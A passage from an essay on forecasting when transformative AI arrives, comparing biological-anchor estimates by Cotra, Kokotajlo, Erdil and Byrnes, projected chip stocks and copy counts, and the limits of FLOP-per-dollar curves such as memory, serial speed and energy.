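Unfortunately, a stall in current architectures would count against the language-model bureaucracies and the game-playing network. Kokotajlo later granted that if the scaling laws broke down, the bureaucracies would fail, and probably the game-playing network too. He put the chance of a breakdown within the next six orders of magnitude at about 20%, and leading models have since used about four of the six. If the breakdown comes, the latest date will rest mostly on simulated evolution, simulated brains and engineering searches, which developers have never tried at anything like this scale. So although a forecaster would most need a latest date after a stall, one who shared his 90% estimate should lower it then.

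Yudkowsky doubted the latest date from the start. He suspected that the GPT architecture, scaled up to the size of a brain, would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Developers have since gone much further than that, but they changed how they train the models, so we can't tell how far the original approach could have gone.

Yudkowsky also argued that the crude method would never be used. In the mid-2000s, someone could have calculated when computers would be able to repeat all of evolution. But researchers learned to train large networks by gradient descent, which adjusts all the parameters a little at a time to reduce errors, and this took far less computation. Since researchers look for methods that need less computation and rarely forget the ones they find, he expects something similar to happen again before anybody can afford Cotra's larger training runs.

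Yudkowsky's imaginary opponent in the essay points out a tension between these criticisms. If the crude method might not work at all, the computation it needs isn't a reliable upper limit, so we can't be confident that it is an overestimate. A new approach might also need more computation than the old one, as deep learning needed more than Moravec had imagined. Yudkowsky concedes that this objection has some merit. He then makes the weaker claim that biological estimates provide very little information about the date, and adds that he expects AI earlier for other reasons.

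*Biological Anchors* quotes a reply from Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, who thought a new approach might take over but saw no reason to be confident that this would happen by 2040. Neural networks had been among the main contenders for most of the history of AI, and frequent changes of approach before 2012 may have reflected a lack of progress. In 2022, these were good reasons to expect the current approach to continue, but they become much weaker if current architectures stop improving.

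A latest date is still of some use to a forecaster who thinks a new idea will probably come before then. It limits how long the wait can last if the idea doesn't come, so it affects the chance of arrival by 2100 much more than it affects the median arrival date.

### How much hardware would already exist?

When somebody finds a new method, they can run it on chips that other people bought for other purposes. The total speed of those chips determines how many copies could work at once:

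number of copies = total FLOP per second ÷ FLOP per second for one copy.

People who work on AI policy call a large stock of this kind a compute overhang and worry that it would make the change too sudden to control.

Erdil estimates that all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second at the end of 2024. If price-performance stays on trend and the world spends $10 trillion a year on data centres, he expects the total to reach 10²⁶ by about 2045. For the compute needed to run one copy, the table uses Erdil's figure for a human brain, Cotra's figure for a transformative model, which is ten times higher, and a lower figure from *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) by Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI.

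| FLOP per second for one copy | Copies on the chips of late 2024 | Copies on the chips of 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Byrnes) | 40 million | 1 trillion |
| 10¹⁵ (Erdil) | 4 million | 100 billion |
| 10¹⁶ (Cotra) | 400,000 | 10 billion |

Finding the same method in 2045 instead of 2024 would allow 25,000 times as many copies. Errors in the roadmap would change that number a lot. If price-performance improved 1.2-fold a year for 20 years instead of 1.4-fold, the same spending would buy about 1/22 as much computation.

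The stock of chips mainly affects what happens after the discovery. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that effective compute would grow by about six orders of magnitude in the first year after AI fully automated AI research at one company, if the company went as fast as possible. Hardware price-performance improving 1.4-fold a year would take 41 years to grow by that much. Most of the growth in that first year would come from better software, but if software research depends on experiments, it would go faster with more chips.

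Erdil thinks the amount of hardware could also affect when transformative AI arrives. He expects the first AI systems that can do all remote work to need at least as much computation as the people they replace. By his figures, the data-centre chips of 2024 were equivalent to about four million brains, too few to transform the world economy. He expects AI to overtake people in economic importance when its total computation passes that of all human brains, which is about 10²⁵ FLOP per second. His projection for 2045 is ten times that, so AI would only just reach the threshold that year if hardware turned out ten times worse than expected. At a growth rate of 1.4-fold a year, making up a tenfold shortfall would take about seven years.

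Byrnes thinks the necessary hardware already exists. He starts from 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals passing through the brain's synapses each second and counts one FLOP per signal. A program that used the brain's methods without imitating individual neurons might need far less. He concludes that 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is more than enough, and gives a 75% chance that a gaming computer from 2023 could run a human-level AI at human speed.

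In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that one gaming graphics card would also be enough to train such a system from scratch. He believes that large language models will never become AGI and that researchers have yet to discover a fairly simple learning algorithm that the human brain uses. Once they have a version of it that does anything impressive, he expects them to need at most about 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence. He guesses that AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years.

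If Byrnes is right, a roadmap for the 2040s cannot help predict when transformative AI will arrive, because researchers already have the chips and are waiting for an idea. He is also not very worried about a growing hardware overhang, since the world already has enough chips for a sudden change. More chips would still allow more copies of the AI, but having a trillion copies instead of 40 million may not matter much if people could not control 40 million.

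Byrnes's estimate of the computation is easier to defend than his estimate of the research effort. The brain shows that some algorithm can learn a great deal with limited computation, but we don't know how long finding it will take. Byrnes compares the search to work on the Riemann hypothesis, which has been hard to prove even though the proof might turn out to be short. That comparison now also suggests that AI could help find the algorithm, although Byrnes expects language models to be no more than a useful tool.

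Cheaper hardware could still speed up the search. One commenter on his essay estimated in 2025 that an experiment with 3 × 10²³ FLOP, very roughly the computation of a human lifetime, cost about $200,000 and would cost $30,000 five years later. More groups could then try more ideas at this scale. The commenter didn't think cheaper experiments were enough on their own to put the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25%. This argument depends on hardware prices over the next few years, which a forecaster can predict without a long roadmap.

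### What does a FLOP-per-dollar curve leave out?

A curve of FLOP per dollar counts all operations as equally useful. This works fairly well for current architectures because chipmakers design chips for them, but it could be badly wrong for a different method.

Memory is one reason, because matching a brain can seem to take one graphics card or a hundred, depending on whether one counts operations or data. A critic of Byrnes's estimate argued that a program with 10¹⁴ artificial synapses would have to read about 10¹⁴ bytes per second, while the card Byrnes had in mind reads about 10¹². Byrnes replied that the program wouldn't need a separate entry for every synapse. He thinks the brain stores at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or some 12 gigabytes, which would fit on the card. If the critic is right, the price of memory bandwidth would determine when such a system becomes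 cheap, and bandwidth has long lagged behind processing speed. Kokotajlo's thought experiment avoids this problem only by assuming that memory and bandwidth improve a trillionfold too.

Some methods may also depend on doing steps quickly one after another. Yudkowsky notes that a typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can use only about 100 successive steps to recognise something, and it compensates by doing an enormous amount in parallel. Chips can perform billions of successive steps per second, and he thinks a program using long chains of steps could need much less total computation than a brain. But clock speeds have stagnated, so cheaper FLOPs wouldn't help such a program much.

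Connections between chips matter most when one system is too large for a single chip. Kokotajlo's simulated creatures and brains could mostly run separately, so developers could use cheap chips with slow connections, even in different countries. But his brain-sized game-playing network would need thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Two methods that use the same number of FLOP could therefore have very different costs.

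Energy becomes more important as the stock of chips grows. At the efficiency of a Rubin data centre running 16-bit operations, Erdil's 10²⁶ FLOP per second would require about 60 terawatts, well over ten times the world's present electricity generation. At Ho and colleagues' limit for conventional chips, it would take about 0.35 terawatts. Even if chips become as cheap as Erdil assumes, whether that many AI systems could run in 2045 depends heavily on how close chips get to this limit.

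Unusual chips are the hardest to put on a single performance curve. A chip that calculates inside its memory could be poor at training today's models but excellent for a method that reads a lot of data for each operation. Its developers have little reason to mass-produce it until somebody shows that such a method works, which is hard to do without the chip. A roadmap for the 2040s would be more useful if it gave separate dates for different kinds of work, such as multiplying large matrices, reading from huge memories, and running long chains of steps or many small simulations.
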